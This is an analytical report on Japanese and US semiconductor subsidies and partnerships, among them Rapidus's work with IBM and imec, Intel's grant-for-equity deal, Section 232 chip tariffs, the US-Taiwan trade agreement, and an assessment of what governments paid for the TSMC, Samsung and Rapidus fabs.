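The new team will work on photonics, which uses light instead of electrical signals to carry data. Large AI models run on many accelerators at once, and the connections between them can limit the whole system's speed. Co-packaged optics puts the component that converts electrical signals to light in the same package as the processor, which saves power and lets more data through. imec expects even this to be too slow for AI systems in about five years, so it wants the Hokkaido team to design and test prototypes that bring the optics even closer to the processor. The photonic chips for the prototypes will come from imec's existing pilot lines.

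This research will not help Rapidus much with its first 2 nm chips. The team studies the connections between processors rather than the transistors inside them, and it will not run a production line in Hokkaido. The research could help later, because Rapidus also plans to sell packaging, and imec hopes that Rapidus will be among the companies that turn the research into products.

### IBM's transistor and the engineers in Albany

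IBM has contributed much more. In May 2021, it presented a 2 nm test chip with about 50 billion gate-all-around transistors built from nanosheets, which are thin layers of silicon. IBM projected 45 percent better performance or 75 percent lower energy use than the leading 7 nm chips of the time, according to NY CREATES's *IBM Research Debuts 2nm Test Chip with 50 Billion Transistors* (2021). These figures are of little use for predicting how Rapidus's chips will compare with TSMC's, because the baseline is 7 nm and customers can now buy 3 nm and 2 nm chips.

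IBM hoped the technology would enter production in late 2024. IBM no longer runs its own volume fabs and uses Samsung as a foundry, so another company had to do the manufacturing. Rapidus agreed in December 2022 to develop the process further with IBM for its own fab. If Rapidus keeps to its current schedule, production will start about three years later than IBM had hoped.

Under the agreement, Rapidus engineers work with IBM researchers at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State. Samsung, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials also do research there, according to Semiconductor Digest, but they don't necessarily have access to IBM's work with Rapidus. The first Rapidus engineers arrived in April 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab* describes their main task as turning IBM's design into a process for mass production.

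DIGITIMES reported that Rapidus was looking for people who had developed chips at big Japanese electronics companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s. Their knowledge of how a fab works is valuable, but many had a lot to catch up on, because in those years transistors were still flat and no fab used EUV in production.

IBM and Rapidus expanded their partnership to packaging in June 2024. IBM agreed to supply its packaging technology for high-performance chips and to train Rapidus engineers by working with them at its North American sites (IBM, 2024). The collaboration is part of Rapidus's state-funded packaging project.

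IBM staff have since moved in the other direction, with about ten IBM engineers helping at the Chitose plant by July 2025, according to SemiMedia's *IBM strengthens alliance with Rapidus to target sub-1nm chip technologies* (2025). TrendForce's *Japan's Chip Push in Spotlight* (2026) cites a local newspaper report that IBM also oversees core production systems there. Wedelek's *IBM otwiera nowe biuro w Japonii zacieśniając współpracę przy wdrożeniu litografii 2nm* (October 2026) reports that IBM has opened an office in the city. Rapidus evidently still needs IBM's help more than a year after starting its pilot line.

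### Japan's own research center

Japan planned its own research center, the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), to go with the new factory. It was about to open when Rapidus and imec signed their memorandum. Rapidus would handle production and LSTC would be the national hub for research on technologies beyond 2 nm, according to Leuven MindGate's *Imec and Rapidus sign Memorandum of Cooperation* (2022). Under the memorandum, imec and Rapidus would "consider" working with LSTC. Four years later, LSTC is imec's partner in setting up the Hokkaido base.

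LSTC therefore matters more for later generations of chips than for the one Rapidus is struggling with now. If LSTC can develop important parts of a future process, Rapidus will have less need to license them from abroad. But a research center can't replace IBM's help in the fab, and LSTC's photonics work relies on imec.

Japan also needs more engineers. In June 2024, Rapidus signed an agreement on training and research with Hokkaido University, which described a skills shortage as one of the region's challenges (Hokkaido University, 2024). A student who began a four-year degree that year would graduate in 2028, after production is due to start.

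### What partners can teach

A research partner can give a chipmaker the order of the manufacturing steps, the materials, the transistor's dimensions and the machine settings that worked in the laboratory. Engineers who work beside the partner's staff also learn things that are hard to write down, such as which odd measurements are worth investigating. This help saves years, and Rapidus would almost certainly not have made working 2 nm transistors within two years of starting construction if it had begun from nothing.

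A fab has to make good chips consistently, while a laboratory can succeed by making a few excellent ones. Many of the problems that reduce yield are too rare for a laboratory to study. If a worn part ruined one wafer in 500, a laboratory running 20 wafers a week would see this about twice a year and might put it down to bad luck. A fab running 6,000 wafers a month, roughly Rapidus's planned starting capacity, would see it about 12 times a month. Its engineers could compare the ruined wafers and find the machine they had all passed through.

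A larger fab also has several machines for the same step, and engineers have to make them all produce the same result. Settings from another site are only a starting point, because even machines of the same model differ slightly. Because Rapidus has chosen to process wafers one at a time in every step, it will also need a new recipe for any step that IBM developed for batches.

NIST reported that early yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab matched those of similar fabs in Taiwan. TSMC was copying a process it had already run in volume, and it could send people who had run it. Rapidus's transfer from IBM is harder because IBM never mass-produced its 2 nm process, which leaves Rapidus with no proven factory to copy.

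The reported trouble with memory cells is consistent with this, since Rapidus had working transistors more than a year earlier. Shilov also reports serious difficulties with EUV, one of the first subjects imec and Rapidus planned to study together. The EUV difficulties aren't good evidence that imec's help was poor, because printing a fine pattern on a shared research line is a different task from printing it on thousands of wafers in a new fab.

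Experience with volume production doesn't guarantee success either. Samsung has made advanced chips for decades, belongs to imec's program and does research at Albany, yet it still struggles with its 2 nm yield. But for Rapidus, the lack of volume orders that James found is the more immediate problem. The government can pay for test wafers, and Rapidus will learn a good deal from them, but customers' products will expose weaknesses that its own test designs miss.

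### How independent can the factory be?

No advanced fab is strictly independent. TSMC also needs ASML's machines and American design software. METI did not promise full independence when it backed the agreement with imec. Nishimura spoke of making supply chains stronger in "like-minded countries and regions", which implies relying on allies. A more realistic aim than full independence is a fab that Japan controls and that could keep running if a foreign partner left.

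If IBM withdrew now, Rapidus would lose experienced help while it is still trying to fix its process. A withdrawal after several years of successful production would do less damage, because by then Rapidus's own engineers would understand the process better than anyone at IBM and could keep making 2 nm chips for as long as the license allowed. In either case, losing imec would do less damage than losing IBM, because imec contributes less to the first production line.

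The dependence could return with each new node, because Rapidus would have to pay for the next round of research while its first fab was still losing money. Hsiao reports in *IBM eyes deeper partnership with Rapidus for sub-1nm chip development* that IBM wants to extend the partnership to chips below 1 nm. This would cost Rapidus less than developing every process alone, but it would leave an American company with a large say in what the Japanese fab can make next.

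Mukesh Khare, IBM's head of chip research, has said that IBM might have Rapidus make its future sub-1 nm chips, according to SemiMedia. That would give IBM a reason to keep helping Rapidus, though it could also turn to Samsung. In September 2025, Koike named IBM and the American chip designer Tenstorrent as the leading potential customers, TrendForce reports. Rapidus may therefore depend on IBM for some of its first orders as well as for its process.

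## How the US moved from grants to tariffs, tax credits and government shares

Japan kept funding Rapidus year by year and became a shareholder in 2026. The United States changed its approach after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it and in July made its tax credit more generous. The administration left TSMC's and Samsung's signed awards in place, exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for shares in the company, and used tariffs and tariff threats to press companies for new investment.

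### Intel's grants become shares

According to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), Commerce awarded Intel $3.2 billion in September 2024 for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department, and $7.9 billion that November for the company's commercial fabs. Intel had received $2.2 billion of the November award by August 2025.

On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. The purchase cost $8.9 billion and gave the government 9.9 percent of the company. The government paid with funds that the Commerce Department had already awarded.

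| Part of Intel's awards | Amount | What the August 2025 deal did |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial grant, already paid | $2.2 billion | Intel keeps it, and the government gives up its rights to reclaim money or share profits |
| Commercial grant, awarded but unpaid | $5.7 billion | Pays for shares |
| Secure Enclave award | $3.2 billion | Pays for shares, and Intel must still deliver the program |

Intel's stock closed at $24.80 that day, according to Tom's Hardware (2025), so the government had agreed to pay about 17 percent less than the market price, a discount of about $1.9 billion.

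A week after the announcement, Intel disclosed that its amended agreement with Commerce had removed the project milestones from the commercial grant and that it had received the $5.7 billion. Some restrictions remain, including a ban on using the money for dividends or share buybacks. The government received 274.6 million shares at once. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as the government pays out the Secure Enclave money.

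Taxpayers can now profit if Intel recovers, but Commerce can no longer withhold grant money if Intel delays a fab.

The shares give the US government little control. It has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, whereas Japan can veto key decisions at Rapidus. The US government also has a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the fabs, because issuing cheap new shares would reduce the value of other shareholders' stakes. Intel warned investors in its announcement that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorized.

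TSMC and Samsung kept their grants. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was considering government stakes in other recipients, including both companies. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the administration did not plan to seek shares from companies increasing their US investment, such as TSMC. It also reported that TSMC executives had discussed returning the subsidy if the government asked for shares. NIST still lists both awards as direct funding.

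TSMC could afford to refuse because it needed the cash much less than Intel did. Chan reports that TSMC made a net profit of $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, its whole $6.6 billion award equals about four weeks of profit.

### A larger tax credit with a deadline

The CHIPS Act gave companies a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they spent on qualifying chip factories and equipment. The tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, raised the rate to 35 percent for property that companies place in service after 2025. Construction must begin by December 31, 2026. Companies that owe too little tax to use the credit can receive it in cash.

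On $10 billion of qualifying spending, the credit is $2.5 billion at the old 25 percent rate and $3.5 billion at the new 35 percent rate. At the new rate, about $19 billion of qualifying spending would earn TSMC a credit as large as its entire grant. The credit has no fixed budget, and Commerce doesn't negotiate it with each company.

Samsung gains from having opened its Taylor fab late. Equipment that would have received a 25 percent tax credit if put into service in 2024 can now qualify for 35 percent. On about $17 billion of qualifying spending, the extra 10 percentage points would offset the cut of about $1.7 billion that Commerce made to Samsung's grant between the preliminary and final terms.

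The deadline may explain the timing of some recent projects. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, less than four weeks before the cutoff, and Samsung planned to break ground on a second Taylor fab by the end of the year. Both companies also had customers to serve, so the timing doesn't prove that the deadline motivated them. Projects that start later, which could include TSMC's proposed Texas fab, may get no credit unless Congress extends it.

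### A chip tariff that spares data centers

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department investigates their effect on national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains. Commerce finished its chip investigation in December 2025 and found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs.

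Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, set out two phases of tariffs (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The first, a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them, took effect the next day. The second would be a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

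The first phase of the tariff covers AI accelerators but exempts them for most uses. Chips for US data centers, research, start-ups, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial products enter without the tariff. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff therefore applies mainly to chips not intended for use in the United States.

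The tariff makes more sense as a charge on exports to China. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 accelerators in China if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. In *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*, Clifford (2026) links the tariff to this deal. Chips made in Taiwan can incur the tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but the tariff proclamation rules out refunds.

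American data centers have therefore paid almost none of the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. Charging 25 percent on all of them would have cost importers about $36 billion. Trump has staked his economic policy on growth in AI, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). Taxing the machines that run AI would work against that growth.

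The exemption could still end. The proclamation required Commerce to report to the president on the data-center chip market by July 1, 2026. The report, which did not have to be made public, had not been published as of late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan also cites a study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google. The group estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have an interest in a large estimate.

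The broader tariff remains a threat. On September 2, 2026, Lutnick said the administration was working on a "targeted" policy that would give relief to companies manufacturing in the United States (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). After the Phoenix ceremony in December, Trump warned that companies without US plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

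### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on trade and investment on January 15, 2026, the day the narrow tariff took effect. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists two promises. Taiwanese companies would make at least $250 billion in direct investments in chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan would guarantee at least $250 billion of credit so that suppliers and other companies could borrow to build in the United States.

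NIST later described the guarantees as "additional Taiwan investment", which is misleading because Taiwan may never have to pay out most of them, and companies may not want to borrow that much. Commerce calls the $250 billion in investments new, but they overlap with existing plans. Chan reports that they include spending by TSMC, which had already pledged $100 billion in March 2025.

Under the agreement, a Taiwanese company that is building new US capacity may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the project is complete, the duty-free limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

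For example, a company building a fab that will make 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month free of Section 232 duties during construction. After the fab opens, the allowance would fall to 30,000, but the fab would supply 20,000, so the company could still sell 50,000 in the United States without the duties. Commerce's fact sheet doesn't specify whether the department will measure capacity in wafers, chips or dollars. The choice matters because an accelerator wafer is worth far more than a wafer of car chips.

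This formula rewards ambitious plans, since a company gets its largest allowance before the fab has made anything. Commerce limits the larger allowance to an "approved construction period", which may stop companies from claiming it for years on projects that make little progress. The allowance is worth little for AI for now, because accelerators for American data centers are already exempt. It would become valuable if Trump imposed the broader tariff.

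### Legal status in December 2026

The quotas were still unsettled months after the signing. Tseng reported in January that the two sides had yet to finalize tariff rates and quotas. In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted them settled before any broader chip tariff began and said "the later the better" about that tariff, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

A second document, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, followed in February. It set a 15 percent general tariff on Taiwanese goods and confirmed that Taiwan's chips would get preferential treatment under Section 232. Taiwan's legislature must review it, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

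The Supreme Court then struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, on which the general rate was based. 應 (2026), in *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*, reports that the administration is using Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, to replace them. The Section 232 chip tariff has a separate legal basis and remains in force.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% tariff on some advanced chips | In force since January 15, 2026, with a data-center exemption |
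| Broader chip tariff | Threatened, not imposed |
| Tariff-free quotas for Taiwanese chipmakers | Promised in the January memorandum; no final rules announced |
| Agreement on Reciprocal Trade | Awaiting review by Taiwan's legislature |
| Section 301 duties on Taiwanese goods | 10% on some goods; a rate of up to 15% proposed |
| 35% tax credit | In force for projects that start construction by December 31, 2026 |

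The Section 301 proposal for Taiwan would exempt chips, computers and servers, and a public hearing is due in January 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. South Korea faces a similar proposal, with duties of up to 25 percent. Those duties would also exclude chips, because Section 232 already covers them, 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. The Korean chipmakers therefore have more to fear from a broader Section 232 tariff. Lee nonetheless treats the Section 301 proposal as pressure on Samsung and SK hynix, and the US did object to Korea's dominance in memory in its finding.

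### Did tariffs bring the larger pledges?

When TSMC pledged an extra $100 billion in March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was investing because it could avoid tariffs by building in America. He said the Biden administration had given TSMC about 10 percent of the money for an earlier $65 billion project, according to CBS News' *Trump announces Taiwanese chip giant's $100 billion investment in U.S.* Biden officials had credited the CHIPS Act for the $65 billion plan.

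Both accounts are overstated. TSMC chose Arizona before the CHIPS Act existed and raised its planned investment to $40 billion before receiving even a preliminary award. Its $100 billion pledge came ten months before the chip tariff, which exempted the data-center chips that drive TSMC's growth.

However, the threat of a tariff can influence a company even before the tariff is imposed. TSMC was planning fabs that would open around 2030 and had to consider what Trump or a successor might do by then. Trump said at the March announcement that chips made in Taiwan would face a 25 percent tariff. With that much to lose, TSMC might reasonably build some fabs in Arizona as insurance.

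Lutnick's comparison also leaves out the tax credit. If all of the $100 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $25 billion at the March 2025 rate and $35 billion at the current one. Some of the spending won't qualify, and some projects may miss the deadline, but the credit could still be several times TSMC's grant. The larger pledges therefore came with a substantial public subsidy as well as a tariff threat.

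AI demand explains the scale of TSMC's expansion better than American tariffs do. Chan reports that TSMC's revenue rose 36 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and that Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. TSMC is also adding advanced capacity in Taiwan and Japan. It would have little reason to do that if it were expanding mainly to escape the tariffs, which would make its exports from those places less attractive.

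Samsung's experience was similar. Its Taylor project was still waiting for customers in mid-2025, months into Trump's tariff threats, and sped up after Tesla placed an order. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm scrapped a planned $45 billion investment in two New York memory plants despite the tariff threats. Lee reports that SK hynix had failed to get US approval to ship more equipment to its factory in China, whose sales were supposed to help pay for the New York plants.

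Demand and tariffs are hard to separate completely, because American customers would pay much of any tariff on the chips they import. Some of the customers who Wei says want more capacity in Arizona may want it because of the tariff threat. Demand determines how many new fabs TSMC needs, but tariffs are a plausible reason for it to put more of them in the United States, and perhaps to announce them sooner.

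The pledges are weak evidence for either side. TSMC has given no end date for its $265 billion plan, and the quota formula gives Taiwanese companies a reason to announce more capacity than they may build. A much better test of Lutnick's claim would be whether TSMC built the fabs it has not yet started if AI demand weakened while the tariff threat remained.

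## What the governments paid and what they got in return

Japan's grants cover about 40 percent of the eligible investment in TSMC's Kumamoto fabs. When the US Commerce Department awarded grants to TSMC and Samsung, they covered 10 to 13 percent of the companies' planned investment, but the US tax credit makes up most of the difference. The Japanese government has provided almost all of Rapidus's funding.

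### The public share of each project

| | TSMC, Phoenix | Samsung, Taylor | TSMC, Kumamoto | Rapidus, Chitose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants or research money | Up to $6.6 billion awarded | Up to $4.745 billion awarded | Up to 1,208 billion yen awarded | Up to 2,354 billion yen approved |
| Loans or shares | Up to $5 billion in loans awarded | None | Loans and interest subsidies requested; no amount published | 250 billion yen of shares bought |
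| Investment behind the percentage | More than $65 billion planned | More than $37 billion planned | $20.8 billion planned and eligible | 2,779 billion yen raised or approved |
| Public share before tax credits | 10% (grant only) | 13% | 41% | 94% |
| Nodes | 4 nm to 2 nm | 2 nm | 22–28 nm and 3 nm | 2 nm |
| First promised start | 2024 | Second half of 2024 | End of 2024; second fab end of 2027 | 2027 |
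| Position in December 2026 | First fab in production; second due in second half of 2027 | Volume production due in early 2027 | First fab in production; second due in December 2028 | Pilot line only; standard chips due by March 2028, AI chips later |

The $6.6 billion grant for TSMC's Phoenix project is about 10 percent of the project's $65 billion cost. Samsung's $4.745 billion grant is about 13 percent of its project's $37 billion cost. The two Kumamoto grants were worth about $8.5 billion at the exchange rates of the time, or 41 percent of the $20.8 billion cost there. The Phoenix percentage excludes TSMC's American loans because TSMC would have to repay them.

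TSMC and Samsung did not get unusually large awards by American standards, relative to what they planned to spend. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the first 40 projects. The awards ranged from 4.6 to 38.8 percent of expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent.

With the tax credit included, total federal support would be about 35 percent of spending for TSMC and 38 percent for Samsung at the old 25 percent rate, and 45 and 48 percent at the current 35 percent rate. These figures assume that all the spending in the original plans qualifies. Some of it doesn't, so the true figures are lower. Even so, Japan and the United States probably offered TSMC broadly similar shares, mostly as a grant in Japan and mostly through the tax system in the United States. State and local aid would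 add a little to the US share.

Rapidus's 94 percent public share counts research money that METI has approved but not necessarily spent. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gave a lower total for state support, 2,454 billion yen, because the state had not yet bought its second batch of shares. The public share would fall to about 52 percent if Rapidus met its targets of 1 trillion yen from private shareholders and 2 trillion yen in loans, and the state completed its planned share purchases and added 300 billion yen for research. If the state guaranteed all the loans, however, taxpayers would bear the risk on about 84 percent of the total.

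A grant can also become a smaller share of a project's value without saving taxpayers money. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed "more appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC's grant now falls within that range because the company announced more investment while the grant stayed the same. As of July 2026, the service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or withdrawn.

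TSMC may also invest less than it has announced. Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The American grant is 2.5 percent of TSMC's $265 billion plan but 15 percent of that $44 billion. The approvals may understate TSMC's commitment, since its American subsidiary can also borrow or reinvest its income. But C.C. Wei told an analyst that the schedule for the $265 billion would depend on the market, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

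GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) has the best public figures on actual payments. Commerce had paid companies $13.1 billion by April 2026, including $7.865 billion to Intel and about $5.2 billion to all other recipients combined. TSMC received $1.5 billion in late 2024 and has probably received more since, because Commerce certified the company's first fab as complete in June 2025. The award for that fab is $2.9 billion, though this may include some of the loan.

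### What the companies promised

Each milestone in an American award has an "anticipated" date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, which it must meet to receive the payment. Each project also has a clawback date, after which Commerce may demand its money back if the project is unfinished. In April 2026, GAO found nine milestones past their anticipated dates and none past its due date.

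These terms can be renegotiated. Commerce let one company delay the completion of two projects by two years so that the company could add another elsewhere, and it dropped Intel's remaining milestones as part of the deal for shares. GAO has criticized the program's fraud controls. MeriTalk reports that Commerce had neither documented how it would monitor those controls nor considered audits to recover overpayments.

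Companies that received more than $150 million generally had to agree to share unexpectedly high profits. GAO found such agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects. The median threshold was $7.7 billion in profit, and the median government share was 22 percent. Commerce didn't expect to collect much, because it set the thresholds well above the companies' forecasts. It mainly wanted to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to get a bigger grant. The AI boom may have brought some thresholds within reach, but GAO does not publish TSMC's or Samsung's. Commerce had removed profit sharing from two projects by April 2026, and GAO doesn't name those either.

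The government has done far better on its Intel shares. It agreed to pay $8.9 billion for them in August 2025, and GAO valued them at about $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026. That paper gain of nearly $36 billion is larger than all the direct funding Commerce has awarded under the program, about $31.7 billion, though the share price could fall again. The government has no comparable stake in TSMC or Samsung, whose profits have also risen sharply.

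Samsung accepted the same five-year limit on stock buybacks as TSMC. The limit probably has little effect on TSMC, because it doesn't cover dividends. TSMC paid about $15 billion in dividends in 2025, more than twice its whole grant. GlobalFoundries made no such commitment and later announced $500 million in buybacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*.

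The American limits on expanding in China also apply to other countries of concern, and recipients must restrict how they share intellectual property. These conditions apply to companies' operations outside the subsidized fabs. TSMC and Samsung both have factories in China, so the limits on expansion may matter more to them than the ban on buybacks.

Japan asks for a longer commitment to production. A company that receives a fab grant must keep producing for at least ten years and try to increase output when chips are scarce. If it breaks the terms, METI can revoke its certification and demand the money back. JASM also states in its plan that it will buy wafers mainly from Japanese suppliers. DIGITIMES reported a firmer requirement that at least half come from Japanese manufacturers.

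JASM's promise to run its second fab closer to full capacity during a shortage would probably add few AI chips, because a 3 nm fab would probably be full already if those chips were scarce. METI has also accepted less output than JASM first promised. In October 2026, it approved a cut of about 18 percent in the first fab's planned capacity.

No published condition in either country reserves chips for AI. Japan comes closest to reserving them for domestic customers. According to METI, JASM plans to sell chips from its second fab mainly to Japanese buyers, and TSMC promises to discuss extra supply for them "in good faith" if the government asks during a shortage. TSMC promises only to discuss it, and would still have to honor its contracts with other customers. Some American recipients gave the Defense Department commitments such as priority access to critical technologies, but GAO doesn't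 say whether TSMC or Samsung did. Confidential terms could go further, since METI left trade secrets out of its published summary. Otherwise, TSMC can sell chips from Phoenix or Kumamoto to any customer that export rules allow.

### The cost of making chips outside Taiwan

TSMC discloses the cost gap only through its effect on gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the chips. In October 2025 it expected its overseas fabs to lower that year's margin by 1 to 2 percentage points, Taiwan News reported. In July 2026 TSMC forecast a reduction of 2 to 3 points in the early stages of its overseas expansion and 3 to 4 points later.

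TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so losing 2 to 3 percentage points of margin would cost it $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Over roughly one and a half to two years, that would add up to more than the entire American grant.

The margin figures alone aren't enough to calculate how much more a chip costs to make abroad, because the answer also depends on the overseas fabs' share of TSMC's revenue. Suppose chips made in Taiwan earn a 70 percent margin, so that $100 of sales costs $30 to produce, and that overseas fabs lower the company's overall margin by 2.5 percentage points. If those fabs bring in 10 percent of sales, their costs must be about $55 per $100 of sales, over 80 percent higher than in Taiwan. If they bring in 20 percent, their costs are about $42.50, or roughly 40 percent higher.

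Even these results could be misleading. New fabs are expensive at first wherever they are, and Kumamoto's older chips would probably earn less than leading-edge ones even if they were made in Taiwan. Subsidies, on the other hand, may make the overseas fabs look more profitable by reducing the equipment costs that TSMC deducts from its sales. If TSMC charges more for wafers from Arizona, the real cost gap is also larger than it appears from the margin. TSMC reports one figure for all its overseas fabs, which doesn't show whether Japan is cheaper than the United States. The company has some incentive to emphasize the expense when it negotiates with governments and customers, but it would face legal trouble if it misled investors.

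Before the CHIPS Act, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's lobby, argued in its *Summary of Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing Report* (2020) that $20 billion to $50 billion in grants and tax breaks would turn the United States from an unattractive place to build a fab into the most attractive one outside China. The SIA's members stood to receive the money. GAO adds that costs are lower in some countries partly because their governments have supported chipmaking for decades. That part of the cost gap could therefore change if governments changed their policies.

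Competition between governments also raises the price of attracting a fab, because a company with several possible sites can ask for more than its extra costs. In January 2022, METI justified its program partly by noting that foreign governments were offering the equivalent of hundreds of billions of yen per project.

### Would the companies have built the fabs anyway?

Economists call a subsidy "additional" to the extent that it produces investment that would not otherwise have happened. Commerce tried to test for this before making awards. Its staff estimated how profitable a project would be without a grant, counting the tax credit and any state or local aid. They then worked out how much more the project would have to earn for the company to invest, according to GAO.

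This is a sensible method, but it depends heavily on forecasts, and companies supply much of the information. The 2024 forecasts may have been too low. TSMC's gross margin was 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and reached 67.7 percent by the second quarter of 2026. A grant that seemed necessary in 2024 might look unnecessary now, although Commerce could not have known that.

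The $2.9 billion award for TSMC's first Phoenix fab is the hardest to defend on these grounds, because the company started building before the CHIPS Act became law. It could have influenced the decision to build only if TSMC was already counting on a subsidy. But if the government had refused the award, other companies could have learned to wait for money before building.

According to a METI question-and-answer document, Japan's grants normally cover only spending after NEDO approves them, though METI allows exceptions for urgent orders. JASM began investing in its first fab two months before METI certified it, so any grant for that early spending would have needed an exception. Officials also can't use the rule to identify a company that has already decided to build but waits for approval before signing contracts.

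The evidence on whether government funding affected later fabs is mixed. When TSMC delayed its second Phoenix fab in January 2024, it gave uncertainty about CHIPS funding as one reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that trade publications reported Samsung was pressing the US government to pay faster. Slow funding may have delayed the projects, but companies negotiating for grants also have an incentive to say it did. Two years later, TSMC moved the second fab's opening forward because of customer demand, without a larger grant.

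Public money has a clearer effect on the second Kumamoto fab. Newtalk reports that TSMC has tied further expansion there to additional support from Japan. The seven awards that METI listed in October 2025 total up to 2,164 billion yen, almost all of the existing program's 2,171 billion yen budget, so a larger grant for Kumamoto will probably need new money from Parliament unless METI reduces another award.

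Rapidus is the clearest case of a subsidy leading to investment that would not otherwise have happened. Private investors have provided only a small fraction of its funds, even after years of state support, and the company almost certainly would not have built a 2 nm fab without the government. But private investors held back because the project was risky, so the subsidy that made the most difference is also the most likely to fail. TSMC's first Phoenix fab was a safe investment that the company might well have made with less help.

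### What economic studies can show

Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen estimated the CHIPS Act's effect on employment in a January 2026 working paper. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* summarizes their estimate as a gain of about 15,000 direct chip jobs and twice as many indirect jobs in the affected counties. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in employment in places likely to benefit from the act with the change in a comparison group. One version of the analysis focused on 149 counties that already had a chip industry.

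Chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies, the Congressional Research Service reports. The economists conclude that companies were anticipating the money. But the global chip shortage in 2021 gave companies in the same counties another reason to hire, and the two effects would be hard to separate. The study measures jobs, so it can't show which fabs depended on grants.

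ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, used the paper to argue that the act had made several new fabs and expansions possible, which is more than an employment study can show. If the goal was to create jobs, they were expensive. Dividing the $30.9 billion of direct funding awarded by July 2025 by 45,000 jobs gives about $690,000 per job, before tax credits. That cost should fall as more fabs open, and Commerce gave more weight to economic and national security than to jobs when it chose projects.

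Researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics answered "Maybe" when asked whether the United States could reach its goal of making 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030 (The Daily Reporter, 2025). But they doubted that tariffs would work better than subsidies, because tariffs had failed to revive chipmaking in Europe.

Japan's official estimates are more optimistic. METI commissioned a study of the first Kumamoto fab and a memory fab owned by Kioxia and its partners, which together could receive up to 569 billion yen in subsidies. Three economic models put the resulting tax revenue at 586 billion to 760 billion yen over the construction period and ten years of production, enough to cover the full subsidies.

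The models' estimates vary much more for jobs. Their cumulative totals range from 36,000 to 463,000, depending mostly on how they treat suppliers, household spending and labor shortages. METI warned that the highest estimate came from a method that assumes the economy has no supply constraints. The study also assumed that the fabs would keep producing as planned, but JASM has since cut its capacity. Most importantly, the tax estimates attribute both projects entirely to the subsidy. If the companies would have built part of that capacity in Japan anyway, the government's return is smaller.

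## How many AI chips the new factories could supply

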